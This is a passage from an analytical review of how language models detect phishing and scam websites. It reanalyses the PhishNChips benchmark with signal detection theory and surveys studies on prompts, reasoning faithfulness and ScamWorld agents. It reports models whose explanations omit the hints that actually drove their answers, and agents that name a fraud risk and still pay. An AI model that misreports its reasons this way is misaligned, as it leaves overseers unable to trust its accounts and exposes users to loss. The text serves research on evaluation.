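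Qwen3's false positive rate of 43.3% makes this doubtful. Litvak's table does not list the prompt that produced that figure, but the 96.9% recall beside it matches the recall calculated from Qwen3's results under the domain rule.

Claude Haiku caught less of the domain-matched phishing than Qwen3, 63.0% compared with 94.5%, but blocked only about 2.6% of the honest mail. If Qwen3 kept its d' of 1.77 and raised its threshold until it also blocked 2.6% of the honest mail, its recall would fall to about 43%, below Haiku's. By the same calculation, Qwen3 at GPT-4o-mini's false positive rate would catch about 50% of the domain-matched phishing, compared with GPT-4o-mini's 30%. Qwen3 may therefore have had some genuine resistance, but most of its advantage came from its readiness to block.

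Litvak also points out that Qwen3's recall on domain-matched phishing was at least as high as its recall on other phishing under nine of the ten prompts, and suggests that this reflects a stable disposition in the model. This may be right, but the disposition could be a distrust of all unexpected contracts and proposals, including legitimate ones.

Haiku and Sonnet are better examples of models that kept weighing other signs, since their d' was above 2 on emails where the domains were identical and so couldn't help tell phishing from legitimate mail. This isn't necessarily disobedience, because the rule is only to judge "primarily" by the domains.

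### How much these values can bear

The domain-matched set contains only 73 emails, so the values are rough. GPT-4o-mini's d' rose by 0.87, with a margin of error of about 0.5, so even the low end of that range is an increase. Haiku's lead of 0.5 over Qwen3 has a margin of about 0.6, so the two could be equally good at telling phishing from legitimate mail.

Sonnet's d' under the override prompt is especially uncertain, because a rate of 98.6% means it caught 72 of the 73 emails. Rates near 100% also need a correction, since z(100%) is infinite. The usual correction adds half an email to the number caught and one to the total, which gives Sonnet a d' of 2.00 for 72 emails caught, 2.42 for all 73 and 1.78 for 71. A single email thus changes d' by 0.2 to 0.4, so Sonnet's ability to discriminate may have changed more than the estimate, which barely moved.

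Low false positive rates cause a similar problem. Under the domain rule, Grok 4.1 Fast blocked 1.1% of the honest mail, or about 11 emails. Nearly all of these may have failed the domain check, because the benchmark contains 16 honest emails with mismatched domains and Grok blocked 89% of such emails in Litvak's separate test. Its false positive rate on domain-matched honest mail could therefore be close to zero, and its d' there could be anywhere from 1.4 to well over 2.

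Pooling models with different thresholds can also make them look worse at discriminating than any of them is. Imagine two models that both have a d' of 2. One blocks 50% of the phishing and 2.3% of the legitimate mail, and the other blocks 97.7% and 50%. Their average rates are 73.9% and 26.1%, which give a d' of only 1.28. The pooled d' could therefore have fallen from 1.62 to 1.27 under the domain rule partly because the models' thresholds spread further apart. Litvak has released the data, so anyone could calculate d' for each model separately.

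The formulas also assume that the two bell curves have the same width. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) tested that assumption on three small models that answered trivia questions. It used the probability a model assigned to each answer to separate correct answers from wrong ones. In every condition, these probabilities varied more for the correct answers than for the wrong ones.

The usual way to check whether the two curves have equal widths is to plot z(recall) against z(false positive rate) as the threshold moves. Equal widths give a line with a slope of 1, but Cacioli found slopes of roughly 0.5 to 0.85. When the slope is below 1, recall rises more slowly than it would with equal widths as a model becomes readier to block, so d' appears to fall even if the curves have not moved.

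Unequal widths could explain Haiku's result. Between the domain rule and the override prompt, Haiku's z(false positive rate) rose by 2.40 and its z(recall) by 1.41. That slope of 0.59 is within Cacioli's range, so Haiku may not have lost any discriminability. GPT-4o-mini's slope between the same prompts is 3.3, far outside the range, so unequal widths can't explain its improvement.

Unequal widths weaken the case for a moved criterion in the pooled results. With a slope of 0.6, the higher threshold under the domain rule would have reduced recall from 81% to about 68% instead of 57%, which would explain about 14 of the 38 lost points instead of 24. Nobody has measured the slope for phishing email, and it may differ from the slope for trivia, so on these assumptions the moved criterion explains between a third and two-thirds of the fall.

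### Do system prompts usually move the criterion?

A larger experiment, on when models refuse requests, supports the idea that prompts mainly change readiness. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, gave 13 models harmful requests, which they should refuse, and safe requests that sound harmful, which they should help with. The requests stayed the same across 72 system prompts. The prompts came from eight families, each with its own priority, such as answering directly, refusing harm or asking for clarification.

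The choice of prompt family affected the criterion much more than it affected d'. Gupta and Tanwisuth measure this with partial eta squared, the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain. It was 0.286 for the criterion and 0.080 for d'. All 13 models refused more readily under the prompts that put refusal first than under those that put answering first. Differences in d' between families were small and varied in direction across models. The choice of model affected d' far more, with a partial eta squared of 0.914.

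More detailed instructions had a similar effect. Some prompts only named a priority, some added conditions for applying it, and the most detailed also specified what to do in doubtful cases. As the detail increased, the average criterion fell from 0.51 to 0.44 to 0.36, so the models refused more often, but the average d' stayed at about 2.4. A longer and more careful safety prompt may therefore make a model more cautious without improving its ability to discriminate.

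Three of the 13 models were frontier systems from 2026: GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Because of the cost, Gupta and Tanwisuth tested each of them on only 28 to 30 requests, compared with 850 for the other ten. When they compared all 13 models on the same 28 requests, prompts still affected the criterion more than d' (0.215 against 0.060). But only eight of those requests were harmful, which is too few to draw conclusions about any one of the three.

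The measurements have other weaknesses. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, classified each response as a refusal or not, and a human rater who checked 105 responses agreed with the final labels 69% of the time. The analysis also counts a clarifying question as a failure to refuse, even if signs of harm prompted it. Prompts that encourage such questions could therefore lower d' without making the model any worse at recognising harmful requests. Gupta and Tanwisuth warn that their d' describes refusal behaviour and does not directly measure whether a model recognises harm.

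For phishing, the finding applies best to prompts that set an attitude, like Litvak's six general ones. Even for these, the pooled results don't fit it neatly. Pooled d' was 1.30 under the security-first prompt, 0.92 under the baseline and 0.52 under the efficiency prompt, although pooling may have exaggerated the differences. The finding applies less well to the domain rule, because none of the eight families told a model to judge mainly by one sign. Such a rule changes what counts as evidence, so it can affect d' more directly.

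Cacioli's results also show that a deployer can't assume a prompt asking for caution will change only the model's criterion. In an exploratory test, an instruction to be conservative moved the criterion of the two instruction-tuned models by only 0.01 to 0.11, but reduced their sensitivity by 0.11 to 0.25. Under that instruction, they also refused to answer 8% to 11% of the questions. These models had only seven or eight billion parameters, so larger ones may be able to shift their criterion without these side effects.

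Changing the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model chooses its words, doesn't shift the criterion alone either. In Cacioli's test, which covered seven temperature settings and 168,000 answers, both the criterion and the AUC changed as temperature rose. One model's AUC rose from 0.75 to 0.86 while the share of questions it answered correctly fell from 59% to 34%. Cacioli had expected only the criterion to change, as it does when people in an experiment are rewarded for correct detections and become readier to report a signal without getting better at sensing it.

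A higher temperature spread out the probabilities of the model's answers, which made right and wrong answers easier to separate even though the model had not learned anything. It also changed the answers. An experiment that compares prompts should therefore keep temperature fixed, as Litvak did.

### Measuring the criterion on a fixed scale

A criterion calculated from ordinary test results depends on which examples the test contains. The c values for PhishNChips are measured from the midpoint between its own phishing and honest mail, so a different set of emails would move the zero point. Dong, Hu and colleagues built a test called FLIPACT to avoid this (*Sensitivity or Criterion?*, 2026). Models judge whether a certain tool would be a wise choice in a physical situation, and a simple rule calculates the strength of the evidence.

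In one example, a room is very dry, which is two steps from normal under the rule. A humidifier that adds two steps of moisture brings the room back to normal and scores +2. An industrial dehumidifier that removes three steps leaves the room five steps from normal and scores −3. If the room is dangerously wet, the dehumidifier is the right choice. The model needs the same knowledge of the tools in both rooms, and the correct answer changes only because the situation is different. For any question, a positive score means the correct answer is yes, so zero is the right threshold for every model.

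Dong and colleagues then examined how often each model answered yes at each score. A model's sensitivity is how steeply that rate rises with the score, and its criterion is the score at which it answers yes half the time. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, while the criterion depended much less on size. Two releases of Mistral Small, both with 24 billion parameters, had criteria of +2.18 and −1.10, so the first approved too few actions and the second too many.

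The models' yes-rates jumped once a tool stopped making things worse, but were about the same for slightly helpful and very helpful tools. This uneven response to the evidence is a reason to treat the two bell curves as a convenient approximation of how a model decides.

Apparent reluctance to act can also come from a preference for the word "no". In most FLIPACT questions, "yes" means that the model would use the tool. Dong and colleagues reversed this by asking, for example, whether using the tool would be a mistake. A model that is reluctant to act should now say "yes" more often, while a model that just prefers "no" will appear too willing to act. Of the 16 models tested this way, four had a strong preference for "no" and an almost neutral criterion once the analysis removed that preference. The other twelve remained reluctant to act.

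PhishNChips has no such check, because 1 always means "proceed" and 0 always means "block". A model biased toward one digit would give one of these verdicts more often for reasons unrelated to phishing. This bias alone would not explain why verdicts change between prompts that use the same digits, but it could distort a comparison between models. Swapping the digits' meanings in half of the trials would reveal it.

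Dong and colleagues also moved the criterion without changing the prompt, using a technique called steering. They found a direction in a model's internal activity that distinguished its yes answers from its no answers, and added a small amount of that direction to the activity as the model ran.

On a separate test of when to call a software tool, steering raised one Mistral model's call rate from 37% to 55% and moved its criterion from 0.39 to −0.13. The model's accuracy fell by three points because it made more unnecessary calls as well as more useful ones. Steering worked less reliably in other models. Of sixteen models, eleven moved significantly toward acting, but only four also passed both checks against other directions.

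Training a model to imitate its own steered copy made the change permanent. In Qwen3-8B, this moved the criterion from +2.33 to −2.11, while sensitivity went from 0.47 to 0.55, a change within the margin of error. Accuracy rose from 60% to 64%. Training the model on the correct answers instead raised sensitivity to 1.09 and accuracy to 78%, and brought the criterion close to zero. A model's readiness to block can therefore change with little effect on its ability to discriminate, but that ability limits how much a better threshold can improve accuracy.

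Dong and colleagues tested household tools and software calls, not email. A model's criterion on FLIPACT did not predict its criterion on three of four other tests of when to act. This counts against assuming that a model has one general level of caution, so anyone deploying a model to screen email would have to measure its criterion on email. Litvak's "pre-deployment disposition" may likewise describe only how these models treat email.

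### Why a lower d' can leave the capability intact

The prompt can lower d' as well as change c, so a low d' does not establish that the model lacks the capability. d' measures how well the model's verdicts separate phishing from legitimate mail, and an instruction can make those verdicts worse than the model is able to give.

Suppose that a model can use two independent signs. The link path alone would give it a d' of 1.2, and the plausibility of the story alone would give it 1.6. Together they would give √(1.2² + 1.6²) = 2.0. If an instruction narrows the model's attention so that it ignores the story, its d' drops to 1.2. The model can still judge stories as well as before, and another prompt would restore d' to 2.0.

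Overridden detection can have the same effect. Suppose a model finds 80% of the phishing and 20% of the honest mail suspicious, which gives a d' of 1.68. An instruction then makes it let through half of the emails it finds suspicious, phishing and honest alike. It now blocks 40% of the phishing and 10% of the honest mail, so its d' falls to 1.03, even though it finds the same emails suspicious as before.

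A low d' under one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a missing capability. The highest d' a model reaches under any reasonable prompt is more useful, because it shows the model can discriminate at least that well. For GPT-4o-mini on domain-matched phishing, that figure is about 2.1, so the 1.25 it reached under the domain rule was not its limit.

Even this is complicated, because a prompt can add information as well as lift a restriction. GPT-4o-mini may already have had the knowledge in the override prompt's warning and questions but not applied it because of the domain rule, or it may have needed the reminder to use the evidence in its input. If the domain rule was the obstacle, the model could have detected an odd link and discounted it, or never taken the link into account. All of these would produce the same recall and false positive rate.

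## What models write when they let an attack through

Under the domain rule, the eleven models passed domain-matched phishing as legitimate 457 times out of 803. Litvak collected the full replies to find out why. The prompt asked only for a 1 or a 0, and 176 replies contained little else. The other 281 were longer than 50 characters and gave some reason for the verdict.

These replies represent some models far more than others. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 3 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-4o-mini produced 300 of the 457 errors, while Qwen3 produced four. A model that adds reasons when the prompt asks for a digit is also not following its instructions, so the readable replies may come disproportionately from models that follow instructions loosely. That would make them a skewed sample for studying obedience.

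### The 98% claim

Litvak searched the 281 replies for phrases such as "match", "consistent", "domain" and "no red flags". The paper reports that 98% of the replies explicitly cite domain consistency as evidence that the email is legitimate, but no category in its breakdown is that large.

| Pattern in the reply | Share of the 281 replies |
|---|---|
| Cites domain consistency | 65% |
| Uses explicit "domain match" language | 64% |
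| Uses "match" or "matches" | 43% |
| Says there are no red flags or suspicious indicators | 38% |
| Says there is no mismatch | 27% |
| Cites professional tone in support | 19% |

The figures can be reconciled if the 98% is the share of replies that fall into at least one category, since one reply can fall into several. That would fit the paper's abstract, where 98% of the replies reason in ways "consistent with" the rule. It would not support the stronger claim about explicit citation, since a reply that finds "no red flags" need not mention domains. The categories also lack clear definitions. Oddly, for example, 64% use explicit "domain match" language, but only 43% use the word "match" or "matches".

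The safest estimate is that 183 to 275 of the readable replies (65% to 98%) cite domain consistency. That is 40% to 60% of all 457 errors.

Litvak applies the 98% figure to all the errors to argue that the models read "primarily" as "only". But about 53 replies in the table also mention the email's professional tone, which contradicts this argument. A model that mentions tone has processed more than the two domains, although the tone may not have affected its verdict.

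The search words are also a problem. The domain rule itself contains "mismatch", "domain" and "consistent", so almost any reply that addresses its question will contain them too. Litvak searched only the replies that accompanied errors. A useful comparison would be the 346 cases in which the models blocked domain-matched phishing under the same rule. If those replies also noted that the domains matched, that observation would not explain why other emails got through.

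### Signs that models named and set aside

In about 10% of the readable replies, the model named something suspicious and passed the email anyway. A Grok reply is the clearest example: "Path (/chase/poland/china.php) is unusual but does not override domain consistency." The path includes the name of an American bank. As far as the text can show, the model detected that the path was unusual but let the domain check override that detection.

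Ten percent of 281 is about 28 replies, or 6% of all 457 errors. The true share of overridden detection could be much higher, because the 176 short replies don't show what the model noticed, and even a readable reply may be only one sentence, with little room for a second sign.

The other 253 readable replies fit narrowed attention equally well. A model could write that the domains match and the email looks fine because it never weighed the link's path, because it noticed the path but discounted it and left it out of the reply, or because it couldn't recognise a suspicious path.

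Based on the replies that mention a sign of phishing but dismiss it, Litvak concludes that the failure is "not one of capability but of instruction compliance". Twenty-eight replies are weak evidence for a conclusion about 457 errors, but the models' verdicts are much stronger evidence. Under the baseline prompt, which contained no domain rule, the models let through only about 151 of the 803 domain-matched emails. So at least 306 of the 457 errors (67%) involve an email that the same model blocked under the baseline prompt. Some of those blocks reflected general suspicion, but comparing verdicts still links far more of the errors to the instruction than reading the replies does.

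The paper's introduction draws nearly the opposite conclusion, describing the failure as "informational, not instructional". Each conclusion may hold for some emails, but the replies can't show which ones.

### Why a stated reason may not be the cause

A language model writes its reply one piece at a time, and each piece depends on the ones before it. If the digit comes before the reason, the reason cannot have influenced the verdict. Litvak does not report which came first in the 281 replies.

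A reason written before the answer may still not have influenced it. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied how reasoning models, which write out their thinking before they answer, decide whether to call a software tool. A simple classifier could predict the decision from the model's internal activity, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. Altering that activity flipped the decision in 7% to 79% of cases, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

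This does not happen on every task. *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* (2026) reports a similar test on two-step reasoning puzzles, where the classifier identified the final answer 17.8% of the time before the model began to write, about the same as chance (18.0%). Checking whether two domains match is closer to a one-step decision, so a model may well settle it before writing any reasons, but nobody has tested that on email.

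### Whether the same words drive the verdict and the explanation

The most direct study of explanations in phishing detection is *Evaluating Large Language Models for Phishing Detection, Self-Consistency, Faithfulness, and Explainability*, by Kuikel, Piplai and Aggarwal (2025). They hid words in an email to measure how much each one changed the probability of the model's verdict, and did the same for the model's explanation. They then scored how closely the two sets of weights matched. A score of 1 means the same words mattered in the same proportions for both, and a score near 0 means the two had little in common.

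They ran this test on 20 phishing and 20 legitimate emails.

| Model | Consistency score on phishing | Phishing caught | Legitimate mail passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 0.97 | 40% | 100% |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.95 | 30% | 100% |
| WizardLM-2 7B | 0.12 | 80% | 95% |

The two models with highly consistent explanations missed most of the phishing, while the model with inconsistent explanations caught most of it. One email invited the reader to take a Chase Bank survey but came from an address unrelated to the bank. Llama 2 labeled it legitimate, citing the subject line and the sender's name, and scored 0.99 for consistency. WizardLM flagged it because of the address and the urgent wording, and scored 0.29.

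Twenty phishing emails and three small models from 2024 or earlier can't establish a general trade-off between consistency and accuracy. WizardLM was also the only one of the three trained to follow instructions, which could account for both differences. The Chase email does show that a model can explain a wrong verdict consistently. A high score for a PhishNChips error would likewise show only that the domains determined both the verdict and the explanation, not whether the model could have used the other signs.

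### Experiments in which the cause is known

Researchers test whether a model's stated reasons can be trusted by planting a cause for its answer and checking whether the model reports it. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions, first alone and then with a hint that pointed to a wrong answer. The hints included a claim that a Stanford professor favoured that answer and a claim that the model itself had chosen it in an earlier conversation. Young kept the 10,276 cases in which a model switched to the hinted answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, then judged whether the written reasoning relied on the hint.

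By that measure, the reasoning acknowledged the hint as a reason in 69.7% of the cases where adding it had changed the answer. Rates for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and model size predicted little of the difference.

These rates depend heavily on who or what reads the text. A companion paper, *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026), compares Claude's judgements with the results of a keyword search on the same cases.

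| Hint | Keyword search finds a mention | Claude finds reliance |
|---|---|---|
| A professor favours the answer | 96.8% | 53.9% |
| The model chose it before | 67.9% | 35.5% |
| Hidden data marks it as correct | 59.8% | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 79.8% | 77.7% |
| Someone took it from the answer key without permission | 87.7% | 79.4% |

For the professor hint, nearly all the reasoning contained words such as "the professor suggested", but Claude judged that only about half of it depended on the suggestion. Litvak's search for "match" and "domain" also measures mentions. Neither of Young's methods is a gold standard, because Young did not check them against human labels. Young also examined only cases in which the hint worked. Without the cases in which it failed, we can't tell whether a mention indicates influence, and PhishNChips has the same gap.

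A model's omissions are even harder to interpret when only its final reply is available. In a rougher keyword count, Young found that the models mentioned the hint in their reasoning about 87.5% of the time but in their final answers only 28.6% of the time. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the rates were 93% and 0%. The questions asked the models to select one answer, so they had little reason to discuss the hint in their final answers, though Young describes the gap as suppression. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) reports that 11.8% of the cases in a similar set contained no acknowledgment in either the reasoning or the final answer.

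The PhishNChips replies are closer to final answers than to reasoning, because Litvak prompted the models for a digit and left out slow reasoning models. So if a reply doesn't mention a strange link path, that is only weak evidence that the model didn't detect it.

The prompt can also change what a model reports. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies* (2026) compares hints in a user's message with hints in a tool's output. In two GPT-OSS models, the tool-output hints more often changed the answer without the model mentioning them. A more directive system prompt narrowed this difference in seven of 15 models and widened it in four. If a phishing study finds that models name more suspicious signs under one prompt than another, the prompt may have changed only how much of their reasoning they report.

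Asking a model afterwards why it acted is no more reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three open models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. The models almost always included an expected name, such as Einstein. The researchers then inserted a sentence into the model's reasoning that gave a plausible excuse for leaving that name out, and asked the model why the name was missing.

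| Model | Lists that still included the name | Replies that gave the planted reason |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 43.6% | 35.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 7.1% | 70.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 13.9% | 14.2% |

The drop from over 99% shows that written reasoning can influence an answer. The low disclosure rates show that a later explanation often omits that influence and gives another reason, such as a wish to cover more fields of science. DeepSeek's reported disclosure rate may be too low. The researchers report asking a follow-up question about every list, including those that still contained the name. If they counted those lists as failures to disclose, DeepSeek gave the planted reason for up to 63% of the names it left out.

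When the planted reason was hatred of humans, disclosure fell to between 1% and 18%. A deployer's domain rule is a far more respectable reason, so models may readily cite it whether or not they based the verdict on it.

### The case for trusting incomplete reasons

An explanation can leave out a cause and still describe part of what happened. Zaman and Srivastava (2025) argue in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that tests with planted hints treat incomplete reasoning as unfaithful. They tested three small models with hints like Young's. When a hint changed an answer, the reasoning left out the hint at least 80% of the time. They then replaced that reasoning with three dots, which altered more than 20% of the answers in many settings and 60% in one. The reasoning had therefore contributed to those answers without mentioning the hint.

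Zaman and Srivastava also generated many responses to each question and estimated the chance that at least one of 16 would mention the hint. For the professor hint, that chance was close to 90% in one model and below 50% in the other two. A model can reach 90% even if it mentions the hint in only 13% of its responses, because 1 − 0.87¹⁶ is about 0.9. For hints in hidden data or visual marks, extra responses made little difference.

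The method would still be useful for phishing. PhishNChips records one reply per model for each email and prompt. With 16 replies, an experimenter could count how often a model that passed a phishing email mentions the odd link path. Repeating the count on legitimate emails would show whether the model also calls ordinary paths odd.

### Better tests of written reasons

In a better experiment, the model would list the signs for and against phishing before giving a verdict, so that the reasons could affect the verdict. *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026) tested for this kind of effect by interrupting two small Qwen models after each step of a maths problem and asking for the answer immediately. It found that the models worked toward the answer as they wrote. An experimenter could interrupt a mail screener after it describes the link path, and again after it compares the domains. A verdict that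 changed from "block" to "pass" between those points would be much stronger evidence of overridden detection than the word "override" in a reply.

The same paper found that a model given finished reasoning tends to copy any answer stated in it. The experimenter would therefore have to remove phrases such as "likely safe" from it before asking for the verdict.

Asking for reasons can change the verdict. In tests of risky choices, *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) found that asking for an explanation shifted the choices of conversational models, while more than half of the reasoning models stayed stable. In phishing, asking a model to list every sign might also undo the narrowed attention that the experiment is meant to study. Each email should therefore also go through the original prompt, which asks for only the digit. If the two verdicts differ, the reasons don't explain the deployed screener's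 decision.

The coder classifying the reasons should not know which prompt the model received or what verdict it gave. The coder should also separate replies that only mention a reason from those that rely on it. *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025) uses a suitable test for planted hints, counting a response only if it says that the hint influenced the answer, not if it just repeats the hint. For phishing, the coder could record whether a reply omits the suspicious sign, dismisses it as harmless or sets it aside because the domains match. Only the last would indicate that the domain-matching rule overrode detection.

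The coder also needs replies that gave correct verdicts. *How Can We Effectively Use LLMs for Phishing Detection?* (2025) had Gemini summarise the reasons behind wrong verdicts on websites, so it has the same limitation as PhishNChips.

The strongest check on whether a model's stated reason affects its verdict is to change the sign it cites and see whether the verdict changes. PhishNChips includes a rough version of this check for domain matching. Under the domain rule, the models blocked 54% of the 16 legitimate emails with mismatched domains and 7.4% of the rest. The two groups may have differed in other ways, but the result suggests that domain matching, the reason the models cite most often, does affect their verdicts.

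For individual emails, the experimenter should make the change rather than ask the model to. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) asked models to edit a text so that their own verdict on it would flip. Larger models succeeded more often. Prompts that guided the models through a rationale produced edits closer to the evidence humans had marked, but those edits flipped fewer verdicts. The new verdict also has to come from a fresh conversation, because a model that can see its earlier answer may be biased by it, as *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (2025) explains.

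For the email with the path "/chase/poland/china.php", the experimenter could substitute an ordinary path and run both versions with and without the domain rule. Suppose that without the rule, Grok blocks the odd path and passes the ordinary one, and that with the rule it passes both. This would show that the path affects Grok's verdict and that the rule cancels the effect. Given Grok's remark about the path, the best explanation would then be that Grok detected the warning sign but the rule overrode it. If changing the path made no difference even without the rule, the remark would be weak evidence of how Grok reached its verdict.

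## Asking a model directly and watching it work

A model's written reasons are a weak check on its verdict because both come in the same reply. Experimenters can get a more independent check by giving the same model the same scam in two separate conversations. In one, called explicit assessment, they ask the model whether it is looking at a scam. In the other, called task execution, they give it an ordinary job, such as booking a rental, and it comes across the scam while doing it.

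A model that accepts the scam both when asked about it directly and when doing the job may lack the capability to recognise it. If it recognises the scam when asked but falls for it during the job, it has the capability, and something else caused the failure. Both parts of the test also need comparable legitimate messages, to identify a model that calls everything a scam.

Many tests only give the agent a job and infer from its actions whether it recognised the scam. Tan and colleagues, for instance, count a phishing email as detected if the agent reports, archives or ignores it, or unsubscribes from the sender. An agent that archives the email as clutter gets the same credit as one that spots the fraud.

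### The same websites with a task and with a question

ScamWorld, from November 2026, tests models both by asking them directly and by watching them work. Wu and colleagues rebuilt 363 reported scam websites in 26 languages, including fake shops, rental listings, investment platforms and prize draws. They rebuilt 53 legitimate websites in the same way for comparison.

Each scam site displays a warning sign before the final action, such as paying or logging in. About half of the collected sites already had at least part of this sign, and the researchers added one to the others based on how that type of fraud works. One rental site, for example, asks for a $150 deposit to a private owner through Zelle, an American payment service, and states that the deposit will not count toward the rent.

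Six models from 2026, most of them among their makers' cheaper ones, each used the sites in a browser, with one attempt per task and a short, neutral system prompt. In task execution, the user asked for something ordinary, such as buying a product. In explicit assessment, the user asked the agent to "look around this website", say whether it was legitimate or a scam, and describe the evidence.

| Model | Fell for the scam during the task | Stopped and reported the scam site | Completed the task on a legitimate site | Identified the scam site when asked | Called a legitimate site a scam when asked |
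|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 79% | 94% | 96% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 79% | 100% | 88% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 81% | 100% | 100% | 9% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 76% | 100% | 99% | 8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 72% | 96% | 99% | 2% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 65% | 100% | 98% | 6% |

Overall, the agents identified 97% of the scam sites when asked, but stopped and reported a problem in only 75% of the task runs. They fell for the scam in 492 of 2,262 runs, or 22%. In the remaining 3%, they neither took the final action nor warned the user, for example because they got stuck.

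When asked about the sites that had fooled them, the agents identified 95% as phishing. Those sites were therefore barely harder to recognise than the rest, and a missing capability can explain only a few of the failures.

A missing capability explains the least for Qwen3.8 Flash, which identified nearly every scam site when asked directly but fell for 18% of them while working. DeepSeek had the widest gap, missing 2% of the scams when asked and falling for 35% while working. Claude Haiku 5.5 missed 12% when asked, so a missing capability could account for more of its failures. But Haiku never called a legitimate site a scam, so it may have required more evidence before calling any site one.

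DeepSeek V4.1 Flash also scored the agents' final replies, including its own. This seems to have done little harm, since its judgements agreed closely with human labels on 111 replies, and three other models agreed with it on 99% of replies.

### What the question changes

Asking a model directly and also watching it work shows that it can recognise a scam when someone prompts it to. Wu and colleagues warn that this can't confirm the model recognised the scam during the task, because the direct question and the task use different instructions.

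Asking the agent directly changes where it looks. Agents that fell for a scam took a median of two more actions after the warning sign appeared. They opened an About, terms, reviews or contact page in only 13 of the 492 runs. When they were asked directly, they were told to look around, so they may have identified some scams from pages they never opened while shopping.

The models may also have identified the scams for reasons that would not have helped them during the task. Wu and colleagues checked the answers for 80 of the sites. Every model pointed to fake trust signals, such as invented reviews or licence seals, on most of the sites that had them. But the models explained how the fraud worked on only 33% to 51% of the sites. An agent that distrusts the reviews may still not realise that an $8 "activation fee" is how the site takes the money, and during the task it has to decide whether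 to pay that fee. Some of the fake trust signals appear only on the scam sites, which makes the direct question easier than it would be on the open web.

The question itself may also make the agent suspicious. It offers "scam" as one of two answers and removes the task that gave the agent a reason to continue. Similarly, a person asked whether a banknote is counterfeit will look at it differently from someone who receives it as change.

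If the question makes agents more suspicious, they should also call more legitimate sites scams. They did so for about 4% of those sites when asked, while in task execution they left fewer than 2% of the legitimate tasks unfinished for any reason. With only 53 legitimate sites, it is uncertain how much of the 22-point gap this explains. Under the equal-variance model of signal detection theory, a lower threshold for calling a site a scam would account for about 4 of the 22 points if the agents abandoned all of the unfinished tasks out of suspicion, and for nearly all 22 if they abandoned none for that reason.

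The question could have a much larger effect in email. PhishNChips tested a security-first prompt whose question mentions phishing, and the models blocked more than twice the share of honest mail that they blocked with the baseline prompt, though the two prompts also differ in other ways. A phishing experiment that asked directly and reported only how much phishing the models caught would be nearly worthless, because it would leave out how much honest mail they blocked.

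A mail screener also differs from ScamWorld's shoppers because its job is already to judge the email. Screening with the domain rule falls somewhere between doing a task and answering a direct question, since the prompt makes clear that phishing is the issue but also specifies which sign to judge by. The gap between how a model performs when asked directly and when working may therefore be smaller for a screener than for an agent that reads mail to do something else.

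Some agents speculated that they were being evaluated, and Gemini 3.8 Flash did so in 70% of its runs. When Wu and colleagues removed every run that mentioned an evaluation, no model's rate of falling for scams or reporting them changed by more than 8 points, so this speculation can't explain the main result.

### A warning inside the task

Wu and colleagues also tested Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Qwen3.8 Flash with a modified request. They kept the task the same but added one sentence, warning the agent that some sites may be scams and telling it to check before paying or disclosing anything.

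With the warning, these three models stopped and reported the site in 276 of the 287 runs in which they had fallen for the scam without it. On tasks that involved a payment, they fell for the scam in 2% of runs, down from 34%. On one investment site that promised a return of 8,000%, five of the six models had originally confirmed a $200 payment. With the warning, one model stopped at its first step and cited the promised return and a fabricated endorsement from Elon Musk.

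The warning slightly reduced task completion on legitimate sites. The three models completed all 159 tasks without it and 154 with it. Four of the five failures came from Qwen.

This is better evidence about the original failures than the direct question, because the agents still had a job to finish and got no new facts about the site. The warning mentions scams, so it may raise suspicion as the question does. But if it had only made the agents suspicious of everything, they would have abandoned far more legitimate tasks. They could evidently tell most scams from honest sites while working, and in the original runs they either did not check or did not act on what they found.

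The warning worked only slightly better on agents that had already named a risk than on those that hadn't, so its success doesn't separate those two possibilities. In 132 of the 287 runs, the agent had originally named a risk before going ahead, and the warning led to a report in 130 of them. In the other 155, the agent had named no risk, and the warning worked in 146. A deployer can use the same one-sentence warning for both kinds of failure.

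Another added instruction, that the payments were real and irreversible, turned 77 failures into reports and 61 reports into failures. The overall result barely changed, but agents often changed their decisions when the wording changed. With one attempt per task, if an agent recognises a single site when asked but falls for it at work, the difference could come from this variation. Diagnosing a particular email therefore requires repeating both the direct question and the task several times.

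### Agents that name a risk and go ahead

Agents fell for the scam in 492 runs. In 220 of these (45%), the agent mentioned a risk specific to that website before taking the final action. In the rental example, an agent questioned the Zelle deposit to a private owner and then paid it.

A model can mention a risk without recognising a scam. On a Russian site, an agent noted that it would have to pay a 200-rouble activation fee to withdraw a 100-rouble bonus, and then wrote "so I'll proceed." It described the terms accurately but treated them as an ordinary step. Nothing in the reply suggests that it considered fraud and decided to continue anyway.

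After raising a concern, the agents still went ahead in 328 of 1,433 payment runs (23%), but in only 3 of 360 runs (1%) where going ahead meant giving the site login credentials, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. They were therefore able to act on a concern. They may have learned a firm rule against disclosing passwords and no comparable rule about fees. An unexpected fee is also weaker evidence of fraud than a request for a wallet's recovery phrase, since honest companies charge unexpected fees too.

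Agents that expressed a concern and still went ahead usually gave the user's request as their reason (317 of 354 runs, by a separate count). Some treated a spending limit as approval for any fee below it. These agents obeyed the user, whereas the model in PhishNChips obeys the deployer's system prompt, but the mechanism could be similar.

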